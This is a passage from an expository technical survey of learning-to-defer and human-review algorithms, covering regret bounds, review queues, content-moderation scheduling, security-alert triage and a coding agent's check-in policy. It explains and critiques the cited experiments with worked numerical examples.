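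The regret bound also grows with the number of actions. Dang and colleagues' conference abstract gives a bound proportional to N, while their revised paper gives one proportional to N^(3/2). The guarantee allows the reviewers' accuracy and availability to vary over time, provided these changes do not depend on the algorithm's choices. It also assumes that one fixed scoring rule minimises the surrogate loss on every case, a strong assumption when reviewers change.

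### When the regret falls to √T

For T = 10,000 cases, T^(2/3) is 464 and √T is 100. Dang and colleagues prove the √T order under a "concentrated-score" condition. They give each label a value equal to its probability of being right, and each reviewer a value of 1 minus their expected cost. The condition requires one action, either choosing a label or deferring to a reviewer, to account for at least 1 − 1/√T of the total value on every case, which is 99% when T is 10,000.

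In deferral, this condition can hold only if one label is almost certainly right on every case and the available reviewers are almost worthless, in which case a policy has no reason to defer. This is because the labels' values always add up to 1, and even a free and infallible reviewer has a value of only 1, so a reviewer can never account for more than half of the total. Wherever reviewers are useful, the T^(2/3) bound applies. Dang and colleagues present the condition as a theoretical special case and don't claim that their experimental data satisfy it.

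### Results on news stories and images

One experiment used the first 100,000 stories in Reuters4, a set of news articles in four topic classes. Each of the three simulated reviewers was always right on two topics and guessed at random on the others. In the hardest version, their availability fluctuated and their specialities gradually moved to other topics. Accuracy still rose over the run, and the reviewers were usually right on the cases the algorithm sent them. The algorithm made about 6,100 of its 100,000 choices at random, using a different exploration schedule from the one in the theory.

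A second experiment used CIFAR10H, a set of small images labeled by real people. Dang and colleagues pooled these labels into three "reviewers" and added errors so that each labeled only four of the ten classes well. They also added noise to make the images harder to tell apart and replaced the linear scores with a neural network. The comparison policy used the classifier when its confidence was at least 50% and otherwise picked a reviewer at random.

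| CIFAR10H result | Learned policy | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Average loss, including fees | 0.395 | 0.413 |
| Share of images deferred | 95% | 55% |

The learned policy rarely used the classifier, so its advantage came from choosing the right reviewer. Deferring that often made sense at a fee of 0.05. At the running example's cost of 0.25 per review, the same decisions would cost 0.59 per image, compared with 0.52 for the confidence rule. The learner would presumably defer less at the higher fee, but this experiment provides little evidence about how well it chooses between a model and a person.

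### Learning to correct a reviewer while deciding whether to ask

So far, the policy has used the reviewer's answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies numerical predictions, where a reviewer who errs predictably can be valuable once the system corrects the error. Its algorithm, Response-Aware UCB, learns how to correct each expert's answers while it learns which experts are worth querying.

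Learning to correct an expert's bias and learning when to consult the expert interfere with each other. Suppose a system's own temperature forecasts have an average squared error of 4. An expert's forecasts run 3 degrees too high and would have a squared error of 1 without that bias. Uncorrected, the expert's squared error is 3² + 1 = 10. Full correction reduces it to 1, or 1.5 with a consultation fee of 0.5, which is far better than the system's 4. But early on, the system may have learned to subtract only 1 degree. The remaining bias of 2 degrees gives an error of 2² + 1 = 5, or 5.5 with the fee, so the expert looks worse than the system's own forecast. If the system stops consulting the expert, it no longer gets the forecasts it needs to finish learning the correction.

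This is another way to underrate a reviewer permanently. A standard confidence bound does not prevent it, because such bounds allow only for random error around a fixed average. Here the average was too high and would have fallen as the correction improved.

Before each decision, Response-Aware UCB receives the context, the system's own prediction, and the available experts and their fees. It decides how to correct each expert's answer before receiving it. In the experiments, the correction is a cubic function of the difference between the expert's answer and the system's prediction, so it can remove a constant bias and rescale answers that differ too much or too little from the prediction. The algorithm fits one correction to that expert's past answers and another to all experts' past answers, then combines them according to how well each has performed. It can therefore use what it learned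 from other experts to correct a new expert's answers.

For each expert, the algorithm then calculates

(estimated loss of its own prediction) − (estimated loss after correction) − fee + bonus.

The algorithm buys from the expert with the highest total if that total is positive. The bonus is larger for kinds of cases where the expert's corrected loss is uncertain. The system's own prediction needs no bonus, because the algorithm can check it against the true outcome after every case.

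Montreuil and colleagues prove that the total loss due to unfinished corrections grows only logarithmically with the number of purchases. The algorithm uses this result to limit the damage from early losses. It gives less weight to losses from unfamiliar kinds of case, where a single misleading figure could distort the estimate most, and it doubles the bonus that would otherwise be enough. With high probability, its regret is then of order √T·log T. Regret is measured against a policy based on the true probabilities of all outcomes and answers, but this policy must also choose an expert and a correction before seeing the answer.

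The proof assumes that errors are bounded, that a fixed linear formula gives the best correction in each context, and that other linear formulas give the expected losses. It also assumes that asking the person does not change the outcome. This assumption is safe for weather forecasts, but not when a doctor's review leads to treatment, which can change the outcome.

On one synthetic and three temperature datasets, Response-Aware UCB had a total cost 2% to 7% below the best of seven bandits that used answers without correcting them. Some of those seven discounted old data or restarted after apparent changes. On two of the datasets, Response-Aware UCB requested an answer every time, so deciding when to ask did not contribute to the gain there. A simpler UCB router with the same correction method did equally well on three of the four datasets, so most of the benefit seems to come from correcting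 the answers.

None of the experts in these tests was a person. The method could in principle correct for a human reviewer's consistent overestimates, but only where true outcomes become known. If the reviewer's answer is the only label, the system cannot measure the reviewer's bias.

### Asking for help when uncertain

The algorithms above use uncertainty to decide which option to try. *MixUCB* (Su, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide when to ask a person. It builds on an ordinary contextual bandit that chooses among several actions, such as treatments. The learner finds the action with the highest upper bound. If the gap between that action's upper and lower bounds is at least a chosen threshold Δ, an expert decides instead.

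The learner updates its estimates from the expert's choice, even if it never sees the result. Under a linear reward model, the learner asks at most on the order of d²·log T/Δ² questions, where Δ is the threshold, so halving Δ can quadruple the number of questions.

If its confidence bounds are valid, MixUCB also guarantees that each time the learner acts on its own, the expected reward of its action is at most Δ below the best. The chosen action has the highest upper bound, so the best action's expected reward cannot exceed that bound, and the chosen action's expected reward is less than Δ below it.

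The protection this offers depends on Δ and on the reward model. In two medical experiments, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned 0, and Δ was 0.625. The guarantee would therefore have permitted an action whose chance of being right was up to 62.5 percentage points below that of the best action. On the medical image dataset, even the best linear reward model in hindsight earned only about a tenth of what a linear classifier did. With a reward model that poor, there is no reason to expect the confidence bounds to be valid. MixUCB still outperformed a bandit that never queried an expert, largely because the simulated experts were always right.

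### The objection to bandit formulations

DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* that a bandit is the wrong model for learning to defer. In their setting, a developer already has correctly labelled data and wants to train a router that chooses among several experts, which may be large language models. Running every expert on every example is expensive, so the developer wants a good final router from as few expert calls as possible.

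The first objection to bandit algorithms concerns the benchmark. A bandit algorithm is judged against the best policy in hindsight, but the developer in this setting wants both a router that works on new cases and low training costs. No single best policy represents both goals, and the usual benchmark also depends heavily on which policies it includes.

They also argue that regret is the wrong guarantee for this developer because it measures rewards earned along the way. A bandit can earn high rewards by repeatedly using an expert already known to be good, but it may then collect too little evidence about the others to produce the best router. Calling an expert who turns out to be wrong can be more informative than another success, but a reward for accuracy counts that call as a failure.

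The algorithm keeps every candidate router that the data have not yet ruled out. For each example, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to request that expert's answer when the remaining routers disagree strongly about the expert. It uses importance weights to correct for the answers it skipped. In experiments, it matched the accuracy of standard training while using less than 40% of the expert calls.

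The objection holds when the router is trained before use and then stays fixed. It is weaker for a policy that learns from live cases, because a wrong answer given to a patient during learning is a real loss. Regret includes that loss, but a measure of the final router's quality does not. DeSalvo and colleagues also say that a standard bandit has to query an expert on every round, which is true when every arm is a paid expert but not when one arm is the organisation's own model.

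Low regret can also provide some assurance about a final policy. If cases come from a fixed source, an organisation can pick at random one of the policies it used during learning and keep it. On average, that policy's extra loss on a new case equals the average regret per case, which is about 0.05 for a regret of 464 over 10,000 cases. This assurance no longer holds if the source changes, and regret does not measure how many reviews the learning required.

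The criticism of benchmarks also applies to live learning. Reid and colleagues measure regret against the best policy under an assumed reward formula, and Dang and colleagues measure it against the best linear scoring rule. A policy can have low regret by either measure and still defer badly if the formula or rule doesn't fit the cases well.

### What a regret bound does not promise

A regret bound limits total regret, so it does not limit the loss on any single case or prevent most of the regret from falling on one group. Suppose 2% of patients have a rare condition on which the model is right 60% of the time, and the policy accepts every one of those answers. With the costs from the running example and a perfect reviewer, each acceptance adds 0.15 to the regret. Over 10,000 cases, the 200 patients add 30, and about 80 of them receive a wrong answer. A policy could accept all of these answers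 and still stay within a regret bound of 100.

A regret bound that grows more slowly than T eventually rules out such a permanent mistake, provided that the benchmark would have deferred these patients, but this can take a very large number of cases. Averaged over all cases, the group adds 0.003 to the regret per case, so the total exceeds a bound of exactly √T only after about 111,000 cases, and a bound of T^(2/3) only after about 37 million. Actual bounds include constants that can push these figures higher. If the group becomes rarer over time, the bound may never rule out the mistake.

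The benchmark may be wrong about a small group whose features mean something different from everyone else's. If the learner makes the same errors, they do not add to its regret.

Running a separate learner for each group would give each group its own guarantee, but no learner could use evidence from the other groups. If 10,000 cases divide equally among 50 groups, each group has 200. A regret bound of √T for each learner then adds up to 50 × √200, or about 707, compared with √10,000, or 100, for a single learner.

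## Learning when reviewers are few and their answers arrive late

An organisation can save part of a review budget for later, as Reid and colleagues' algorithm does, but a reviewer's idle time is lost. A moderator with nothing to do on Monday cannot review twice as many posts on Tuesday. When a policy defers more cases than the reviewers can handle, the cases wait in a queue, and each new one can delay those that follow.

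Each deferral sends a case to a reviewer, produces a label that can improve later decisions, and takes up a place in the queue. When feedback comes only from reviewed cases, a policy cannot do one of these without the others. The conflict between collecting labels and keeping the queue short is greatest when the policy is new, because it needs many labels and each request delays the next. Saketos and colleagues designed the KL-PBD algorithm for this problem.

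### What a place in the queue costs

In the main experiments, one question arrives each round, and the reviewers complete a waiting review with probability 0.35 before the next round, so they can handle about 35 of every 100 questions. The queue holds up to eight cases, and when it is full the policy has to accept the model's answer. As in the running example, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for a review. Each waiting case adds a penalty of 0.03 per round.

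With b cases already waiting, the marginal cost of deferral is

M(b) = c_r + (expected later cost if the case joins the queue) − (expected later cost if it does not).

The best policy defers a case at confidence level j when

c_e(1 − h_j) > M(b), or equivalently h_j < 1 − M(b)/c_e,

where h_j is the model's accuracy at that level. This is the original cost rule with M(b) in place of a fixed review cost, so the deferral threshold falls as the queue grows.

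M(b) consists of the new case's own wait and the delay it causes for cases deferred later. If reviewers take cases in order, the new case waits (b + 0.65)/0.35 rounds on average. The table includes only this wait, so the figure in the last column is an upper bound on the true threshold.

| Cases already waiting | Average wait in rounds | Cost of the wait | Highest possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
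| 0 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 69% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.14 | 61% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 0.23 | 52% |
| 4 | 13.3 | 0.40 | 35% |
| 7 | 21.9 | 0.66 | 9% |

If the model is right 60% of the time, a review may be worthwhile when the queue is empty but not when two cases are already waiting. When they are, the policy has to accept the model's answers without review, even though 40% of them are wrong.

Regret does not include this loss, because the benchmark faces the same queue. In a simulation with different costs, Saketos and colleagues raised the chance of completing a review in each round from 20% to 80%. The share of correct answers rose from 77% to 96%, but KL-PBD's regret also rose, from 194 to 301. Low regret may mean that reviewers are too scarce for even the best policy to do well.

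In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) study the case where the model's reliability is already known. They find a limit on arrivals and model errors beyond which no policy can meet a safety standard without the queue growing forever. Adding reviewers or improving the model can move this limit, but better learning cannot.

### How KL-PBD decides

KL-PBD does not know the model's accuracy at each confidence level, so it uses a lower confidence bound instead. Suppose the model was right in a share ĥ of the n completed reviews at some level. The lower bound is the smallest accuracy q for which

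n · kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T,

where T is the total number of rounds and

kl(p, q) = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Here kl(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the algorithm the first part of its name. It is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. Before the first review at a level, the lower bound is zero.

In each round, the algorithm adds newly completed reviews to its records and recalculates the bounds. It then treats the bounds as the true accuracies and computes M(b) by planning backward from the last round, when the only remaining cost is clearing the queue. It defers the case if the lower bound for its level is below the resulting threshold.

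KL-PBD guards against the selective-feedback failure by using a lower bound that rises slowly as reviews accumulate. For T = 100,000 rounds, log T + log log T is about 14, so after three right answers out of three, the lower bound is only 1%, even though the average is 100%. With a perfect record, the bound takes 49 reviews to pass 75%.

This caution can also lead KL-PBD to accept a case that the benchmark would defer. Low estimates make future cases seem more in need of review, so places in the queue seem more valuable and the threshold falls. Much of the proof shows that such errors stay small.

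### How many reviews a decision takes

Suppose that reviews are instant, so the threshold stays at 75%. If the model is right 95% of the time at some level, the policy should accept its answers, but first it has to rule out a true accuracy just below 75%. Over n reviews, the chance that a 75% level produces a 95% record is roughly exp(−n · kl(0.95, 0.75)). A mistake could affect up to T later cases, so the policy needs to bring this chance down to about 1/T. For a true accuracy h, that takes about

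log T / kl(h, 0.75)

reviews. Each of them costs h − 0.75 more than accepting the answer would have.

| True accuracy | kl(h, 0.75) | Reviews needed for T = 100,000 | Extra loss from those reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.144 | about 80 | 16 |
| 90% | 0.072 | about 160 | 24 |
| 80% | 0.0070 | about 1,650 | 82 |

The log log T term in KL-PBD raises these numbers by about a fifth. If 21 confidence levels were equally common, each would receive about 4,760 of the 100,000 questions, so an 80% level would need reviews for about a third of its questions. Levels below the threshold add no such loss, because deferring their questions is right anyway.

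Saketos and colleagues proved a lower bound on regret that makes this cost unavoidable. An algorithm that stopped much sooner would do better at an 80% level, but it would too often stop at a level just below 75%, where stopping is a lasting mistake. When reviews arrive instantly, KL-PBD's regret matches the lower bound in the long run, including the constant.

With a queue, KL-PBD's regret is at most of order K log T/γ, where K is the number of levels and γ is the smallest nonzero gap between any level's accuracy and any threshold the benchmark uses. This bound is large when γ is small, but mistakes over a small gap each add little regret, so the regret is also at most of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the gaps.

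Both effects appeared in a simulation with ten levels, instant reviews and 200,000 rounds. Half the levels were above the threshold and half below, all at the same distance from it. Regret was 250 when that distance was 0.25 percentage points, peaked at about 1,600 near 1.9 points and fell to 235 at 15 points. At the peak, levels were far enough from the threshold for mistakes to matter but close enough to need many reviews.

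A second lower bound shows that no algorithm can keep regret growing more slowly than √(KT) for every possible set of accuracies. But the minimum regret it guarantees can be small. With the costs and review rate from the main experiments and 21 equally common levels, that minimum is less than 0.1 over 100,000 rounds.

### What happened in the experiments

Saketos and colleagues drew questions at random from GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (competition mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical multiple choice). They used the datasets' own answers as the reviewers' answers, so the reviewers were never wrong. The table shows average regret after 100,000 questions, over 100 runs, for two Qwen models with about 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. All four policies take the queue into account.

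| Model and questions | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Greedy version | Trusting the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
| 4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
| 4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| 0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 |
| 0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| 0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 |

The last column shows the frozen policy, which uses the share of agreeing answers without adjusting it. It did worst on MedMCQA, where that share is uninformative and the policy's regret was 20 to 65 times that of KL-PBD+.

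KL-PBD+ is a less cautious variant that replaces log T + log log T with log(m/n), where m is the number of questions that have arrived at the level and n is the number reviewed. With a fixed threshold of 75%, it accepts the fourth question after three right answers out of three. But the bound falls as unreviewed questions accumulate, so a short lucky streak can't end the reviews permanently. By the eighth question the bound is 72%, and the policy asks for another review.

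The greedy version uses the plain average instead of a lower bound, and its results depended heavily on early luck. With a third, smaller model on NuminaMath, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across the 100 runs, and the share of questions it deferred ranged from 15% to 31%. Runs that deferred less had more regret, as expected from the selective-feedback failure.

When the confidence score is already fairly good, learning takes time to do better than trusting it. For the larger model on NuminaMath, trusting the score led to a regret of 22 after 10,000 questions, compared with 49 for KL-PBD+ and 130 for KL-PBD. After 200,000 questions, regret was 465 for trusting the score, 120 for KL-PBD+ and 545 for KL-PBD. An organisation that expects only a few thousand cases may do better with a fixed policy if it has evidence that the score is reliable.

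Saketos and colleagues also tested a learner that used similar confidence bounds but ignored the queue, always counting the penalty for deferral as 0.25. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, it had more regret than the policy that trusted the score and learned nothing about accuracy from feedback. The exception was the larger model on GSM8K, which was right about 95% of the time and so rarely needed a reviewer.

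A more accurate model also produces less feedback. Halfway through one GSM8K run, KL-PBD had collected 9,901 labels for the smaller model but 2,649 for the larger one. As a result, its bounds for the larger model were looser, and it kept deferring some cases that the benchmark accepted. Both models are small by current standards, so a stronger model may produce even less feedback.

### Choosing which cases reviewers see first

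KL-PBD decides which cases enter the queue but not the order in which reviewers take them. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, let the system decide both. When a post arrives, the system immediately keeps or removes it and decides whether to also send it for review. When a reviewer is free, the system chooses the next post. The reviewer can then reverse the original decision, so delay does harm by leaving wrong decisions in force for longer.

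Lykouris and Weng cite 2023 figures for Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month per reviewer. At that scale, the software has to choose carefully which posts a person sees.

Their first algorithm, BACID, assumes that the software already knows how harmful each type of post tends to be. It sends a post for review if

β · r · ℓ ≥ Q,

where r is the expected loss per period if nobody reviews the software's decision, ℓ is the number of periods for which people view the post, and Q is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The constant β sets how long a queue to tolerate. Suppose that half the posts of some type do 1 unit of harm per period and the other half do 1 unit of good. Keeping or removing them all then loses 0.5 per period on average. If this is the only type and ℓ is 400, the recommended β is 1/√400 = 0.05. The left-hand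 side is then 10, so BACID sends posts for review until more than ten are waiting.

Reviewers next see a post from the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed. Lykouris and Weng prove that the average regret per period is at most of order √(Kℓ) for K types with lifetimes of up to ℓ. Reviewing everything or nothing can lead to regret of order ℓ. For K = 1 and ℓ = 400, √(Kℓ) is 20.

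When the software has to learn how harmful each type is, the standard approach uses an upper confidence bound on r, so that unfamiliar posts look more worth reviewing. Lykouris and Weng show how this can fail. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but people view a video for only 1/96 as long as a text post. Text posts fill their queue first. Videos can also queue for review, but their queue stays shorter, so reviewers always take a text post. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, nobody reviews a single video in T periods. The software has no evidence that videos are harmful, so it keeps them all.

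This resembles the selective-feedback failure, except that the policy refers videos for review and the scheduling rule always selects text posts instead. Each selection makes sense for the current period, because reviewing a text post prevents more harm. But the rule doesn't account for the value of a first video label for every later decision about videos.

Their solution adds a second queue that holds at most one post. A post can enter it when it is still unclear from the data whether posts of that type do more harm than good, and reviewers always take it first. The number of such posts grows only logarithmically with T, so they take up a shrinking share of reviewers' time. For platforms with very many types of post, another version estimates harm from shared features and combines the queues for posts that take a similar time to review.

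### When labels arrive late

Much of the theory of delayed feedback treats delays as independent of what the learner does, as when a customer buys a product days after seeing an advertisement for it. In a review queue, the policy causes much of the delay. If it requests many labels at once, the labels take longer to arrive, and the policy makes more decisions before it receives them.

Capping the review queue limits the effect of late labels. In the main experiments by Saketos and colleagues, at most eight labels can be outstanding, so delay adds only a fixed amount to the regret bound for each confidence level, however long the run. Lykouris and Weng get a similar result by having reviewers take posts in order of arrival within each group.

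The order in which labels arrive can also distort a policy's estimate of the model's accuracy. KL-PBD's guarantee requires that this order not depend on whether the model was right, but a reviewer may need a minute to confirm a right answer and an hour to correct a wrong one. If ten reviewers each take one of ten cases and the model is right on six, the first six labels will all be confirmations. The average would then be 100%, so a greedy policy would stop deferring. KL-PBD's lower bound would be only about 10%, so it would keep deferring until it had more evidence. But if reviewers abandon the difficult cases, the corrections never arrive, and KL-PBD's bound eventually becomes too high as well.

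### Starting with no reviews

A policy faces a cold start when it has no past reviews to learn from. KL-PBD's lower bounds are all zero at first, so it would defer almost every question. At the review rate in the main experiments, though, about 65 of the first 100 questions still go out without review. Collecting 80 reviews for each of 21 levels would take about 4,800 rounds at that rate.

Réveillard and colleagues study a cold start in which the system does not know what questions are typical of each possible answer. Their most cautious method needs too many cases when the text representation has many dimensions. For shorter runs, they propose a simpler method that assumes questions with the same answer cluster around a central point. It sends questions to the expert until it has good estimates of these centres, then gives each new question the answer of the nearest centre.

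If the clusters are far enough apart and equally common, this method's regret is proportional to N log N for N possible answers. That is roughly how many random questions it takes for every answer to come up at least once. N log N is about 460 for 100 answers and about 6,900 for 1,000. The bound does not grow with the number of questions as long as there are at most e^d of them, where d is the number of dimensions in the text representation. This is no real restriction for modern representations.

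The assumption about clusters is strong, since real questions with different answers can be worded almost identically. A third method, which extends the cautious one with an adjustable tendency to guess, did better than the centre-based method in tests on question-answering datasets. The bound for the cautious method gets worse with each added dimension, but representations with more dimensions reduced regret in these tests, so the theory is a poor guide to choosing a text representation.

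### Asking only when the policy is undecided

Another way to save reviewers' time is to ask only when the policy has no clear favourite. Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, apply this idea to bandits that choose actions at random according to learned probabilities. They measure how undecided the policy is by its entropy,

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

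where π(a) is the probability of action a. With two actions, the entropy is 0.69 when the probabilities are equal and 0.33 when they are 90% and 10%. The algorithm asks a person whenever H exceeds a chosen limit. At a limit of 0.5, it would ask until one action had a probability of about 80%.

The person can either recommend an action, which the algorithm then takes, or penalize the algorithm for choosing an action they would not have recommended. Seraj and colleagues model the quality of the advice by assuming that a recommendation is right with probability q and random otherwise.

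Entropy measures how undecided a policy is, not how much evidence it has. A policy can strongly favour a wrong action after a few lucky results, and its low entropy then stops it from requesting a review. In the bandit setting of Seraj and colleagues, the reward from each action can expose this mistake, but nothing would expose it if the only feedback came from reviews. A policy can also keep requesting reviews to choose between two actions when it already has plenty of evidence that they are equally good. A confidence bound avoids the first problem because it stays wide until enough reviews have come in.

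The entropy limit is also hard to set at a cold start, because Seraj and colleagues choose it by trying different values, which requires data. In their experiments, they simulated the human advice from the datasets' true labels.

Their regret bound seems too optimistic about poor advice. If the algorithm asks on a constant share p of T rounds, the part of the bound for those rounds is of order

pT(1 − q)/(1 − q + log T),

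which grows more slowly than T. But an algorithm that follows random advice on a fixed share of those rounds should lose an amount proportional to T. The bound could hold only if requests became rarer over time.

### Case types that never get enough reviews

Some kinds of case are too rare for a policy to learn about. A type that makes up 0.1% of cases appears about 100 times in 100,000. If the model is right on 95% of them, establishing this would take about 80 reviews, which is most of the cases. If it is right on 80%, the policy would need about 1,650 reviews, far more than the 100 available.

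KL-PBD therefore continues to defer such cases when the queue has room. In one GSM8K run, when seven cases were waiting, it still deferred only levels with at most 20 labels. This caution adds little loss for a single rare type. At an accuracy of 80%, reviewing all 100 cases results in a total loss only 5 higher than accepting them all.

Rare types are a bigger problem when there are many of them. If the 100,000 cases fell into 1,000 types of equal size, KL-PBD would need to review nearly every case, but reviewers can handle only 35% of them. In the simulation with levels on either side of the threshold and a gap of 8 percentage points, regret rose from 87 with two levels to 439 with ten and 2,225 with fifty.

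Merging types or relying on shared features would let each review inform more cases, but would again risk hiding a type on which the model does badly. Saketos and colleagues leave open how many levels work best.

For the rarest types of case, an organisation may do better to set a fixed rule than to wait for the policy to learn one. With instant reviews and a threshold of 75%, KL-PBD needs at least 49 reviews of a type before it accepts that type. If a type has fewer cases than that, every one will go to a reviewer, even if the model never makes a mistake.

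## Systems that learn from analysts' corrections and users' approvals

People can express what they want from a deferral policy by writing a fixed rule for rare cases, correcting a model's answer, or approving or refusing an action it proposes. A correction gives the reviewer's own answer, while an approval or refusal shows only whether someone would allow that particular action. A rule such as "never delete files" covers actions that nobody has proposed yet, but people have to write it without seeing those actions.

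### Corrections to security alerts

Security teams often receive more than 10,000 automated alerts a day, many of them false alarms. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents L2DHF (learning to defer with human feedback), which selects the alerts an analyst should check.

A predictive model made up of four classifiers first rates each alert as critical, high, medium, low or normal. L2DHF then looks for the alert in a store of alerts that analysts have already checked. If it finds a match, it uses the analyst's earlier rating, even if it differs from the model's. For the remaining alerts, a reinforcement-learning agent decides whether to accept the model's rating or defer to an analyst. The agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

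The agent bases each decision on a list of numbers called the state:

- The first number is the model's rating, from 4 for critical to 0 for normal.
- Each feature of the alert then has a number giving the rating of the stored alerts that share its value. If there are none, or their ratings differ, the number is 10, meaning unknown.
- Another number gives the rating of the group of stored alerts that is closest to the new one on average.
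- The last number is 10 until an analyst checks the alert, and then becomes the analyst's rating.

Accepting always earns a reward of 0. Deferring an alert that the model rated correctly earns −5. Deferring one that it rated wrongly earns a positive reward R, which is larger for more serious alerts. If h is again the model's accuracy, deferring earns more than accepting on average when R(1 − h) > 5h. The last column of the table gives the resulting deferral threshold, which ignores any effect on later rewards.

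| Analyst's rating | Reward for catching an error (R) | Deferring pays if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 9 | 64% |
| High | 7 | 58% |
| Medium | 5 | 50% |
| Low | 3 | 38% |
| Normal | 1 | 17% |

The agent doesn't have the analyst's rating in advance, so it has to weigh these possibilities together. Even so, the thresholds are low for security work. If the model correctly rates 70% of some type of critical alert, the agent gets more reward by accepting all the ratings for that type, including the 30% that are wrong. Accepting a wrong rating carries no penalty, because nobody checks it. Jalalvand and colleagues did not tune the rewards, and an organisation could choose others.

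### Twelve simulated weeks

Jalalvand and colleagues simulated 12 weeks of work at about 400 alerts an hour, using two public datasets of network traffic, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. The datasets' labels stood in for a single analyst who never made a mistake, and no real analysts took part. The simulated analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, which took from 1 minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one. When the time ran out, the remaining alerts kept the model's rating. The comparison was a fixed policy that accepted a rating if at least three of the four classifiers agreed on it.

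| Critical alerts | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of L2DHF | 97.7% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the fixed policy | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| Share that L2DHF had time to process | 99.7% | 63% |

The accuracies of L2DHF and the fixed policy cover only the alerts that each had time to process. CICIDS2017 supplied 553 critical alerts. The model rated about 345 of them correctly, and L2DHF processed 348. L2DHF takes alerts in order of the model's rating, so a critical alert that the model rates as normal goes to the back of the queue. L2DHF's perfect score may therefore mean mainly that it processed the critical alerts that the model had already rated correctly and never reached the others.

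The figures for normal alerts fit this explanation. L2DHF processed about 20,900 of them, close to the roughly 20,800 that the model had wrongly rated as threats. The simulated analyst's corrections did help here, since 95% of these alerts ended up with the right rating.

The result on UNSW-NB15 is stronger, since L2DHF processed nearly every critical alert. But the fixed policy deferred far fewer alerts there, so L2DHF's higher accuracy came partly from using more of the analyst's time. Jalalvand and colleagues did not test a fixed policy that accepted a rating only when all four classifiers agreed. Such a policy would also have used more of the analyst's time, and might have closed part of the accuracy gap.

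They also report that L2DHF deferred 37% fewer alerts on UNSW-NB15 in the last 500 hours than in the first 500, with the average falling from 16 an hour to 10. On CICIDS2017, the average was 13 in both periods.

Deferrals on UNSW-NB15 could have fallen even if the agent had not learned to defer more selectively. The agent made 75% of its choices at random at first, and a preset schedule then reduced this share. The published formula implies an average of 38% over the first 500 hours and 8% over the last 500. If random choices split evenly between accepting and deferring, making fewer of them would by itself have reduced deferrals. As the store grew, it also removed more repeat alerts before they reached the agent.

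In their survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) place L2DHF in the lowest of three evidence tiers because its feedback was simulated. They also call its accuracy measure non-standard, but they read "AP" as average precision, whereas Jalalvand and colleagues use it to mean alert prioritisation.

### When a wrong correction enters the store

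If an analyst mistakenly rates a critical alert as normal, L2DHF changes the model's rating to "normal" whenever the same alert comes back, even if the model rates it as critical every time. It also removes the alert before the agent can defer it, so no analyst sees it again.

A single wrong review is enough to cause this failure, because the store then marks the question as settled. In the selective-feedback failure from the running example, the policy stops deferring only after several misleading reviews.

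The mistake can also affect similar alerts, since the agent's state depends on the ratings of stored alerts. Jalalvand and colleagues suggest periodically retraining the predictive model on the store, which would pass the mistake on to the model too. L2DHF cannot revise a stored rating, and the researchers propose a second reviewer or regular expert audits as a remedy. The experiments could not show how much damage such mistakes do, because the simulated analyst made none and the model was never retrained.

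### Approvals and denials of a coding agent's actions

A coding agent uses a language model to edit files and run commands for a software developer. It defers by pausing to ask the developer, which *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) calls a check-in. The paper's agent, also named Hedwig, learns when to check in from a developer's earlier decisions.

Hedwig first compares each proposed action with hard constraints, such as a ban on writing to a certain folder. If none applies, a logistic regression gives the action a score between 0 and 1. It uses 13 features, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it touches security-related files, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. The score leads to one of three outcomes:

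- Above 0.90, the action goes ahead and appears only in a summary at the end of the session.
- From 0.20 to 0.90, it goes ahead, but Hedwig flags it for the developer to inspect afterwards.
- Below 0.20, Hedwig asks first.

Approvals and denials change how often the agent checks in, but Hedwig handles corrections separately. If the developer rewrites some code or explains a preference, Hedwig saves a short note and gives it to the language model when a related task comes up, which can change how the agent writes code. The language model never receives the scores, but it affects them because one of the 13 features is its reported confidence in the proposed action. In a demonstration based on 14 invented decisions, the weight on this feature rose more than any other, which makes check-ins less likely when the model is confident.

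The lowest band is so narrow that, if the score is the probability that the developer would approve, Hedwig goes ahead with an action that the developer has a 75% chance of refusing. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 20% makes sense only if a check-in is 80% as bad as an unwanted action. Yet Shukla and colleagues estimate that a needless check-in takes two seconds of the developer's time, and they consider a missed one worse. Flagging the action and running the project's tests reduce the harm, but both happen after the agent has made the change.

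### One update after an approval and one after a denial

Hedwig updates the regression after every decision by the developer. A simplified version with one feature shows how. Let x be 1 if an action changes an API, the interface through which other programs use the code, and 0 otherwise. The score is

s = 1/(1 + e^(−(b + wx))),

where w is the weight on API changes and b is a constant that applies to every action. Let y be 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial. The update adds η(y − s) to b and η(y − s)x to w, where η sets the size of the step. Shukla and colleagues give no value for η, so this example uses 0.5.

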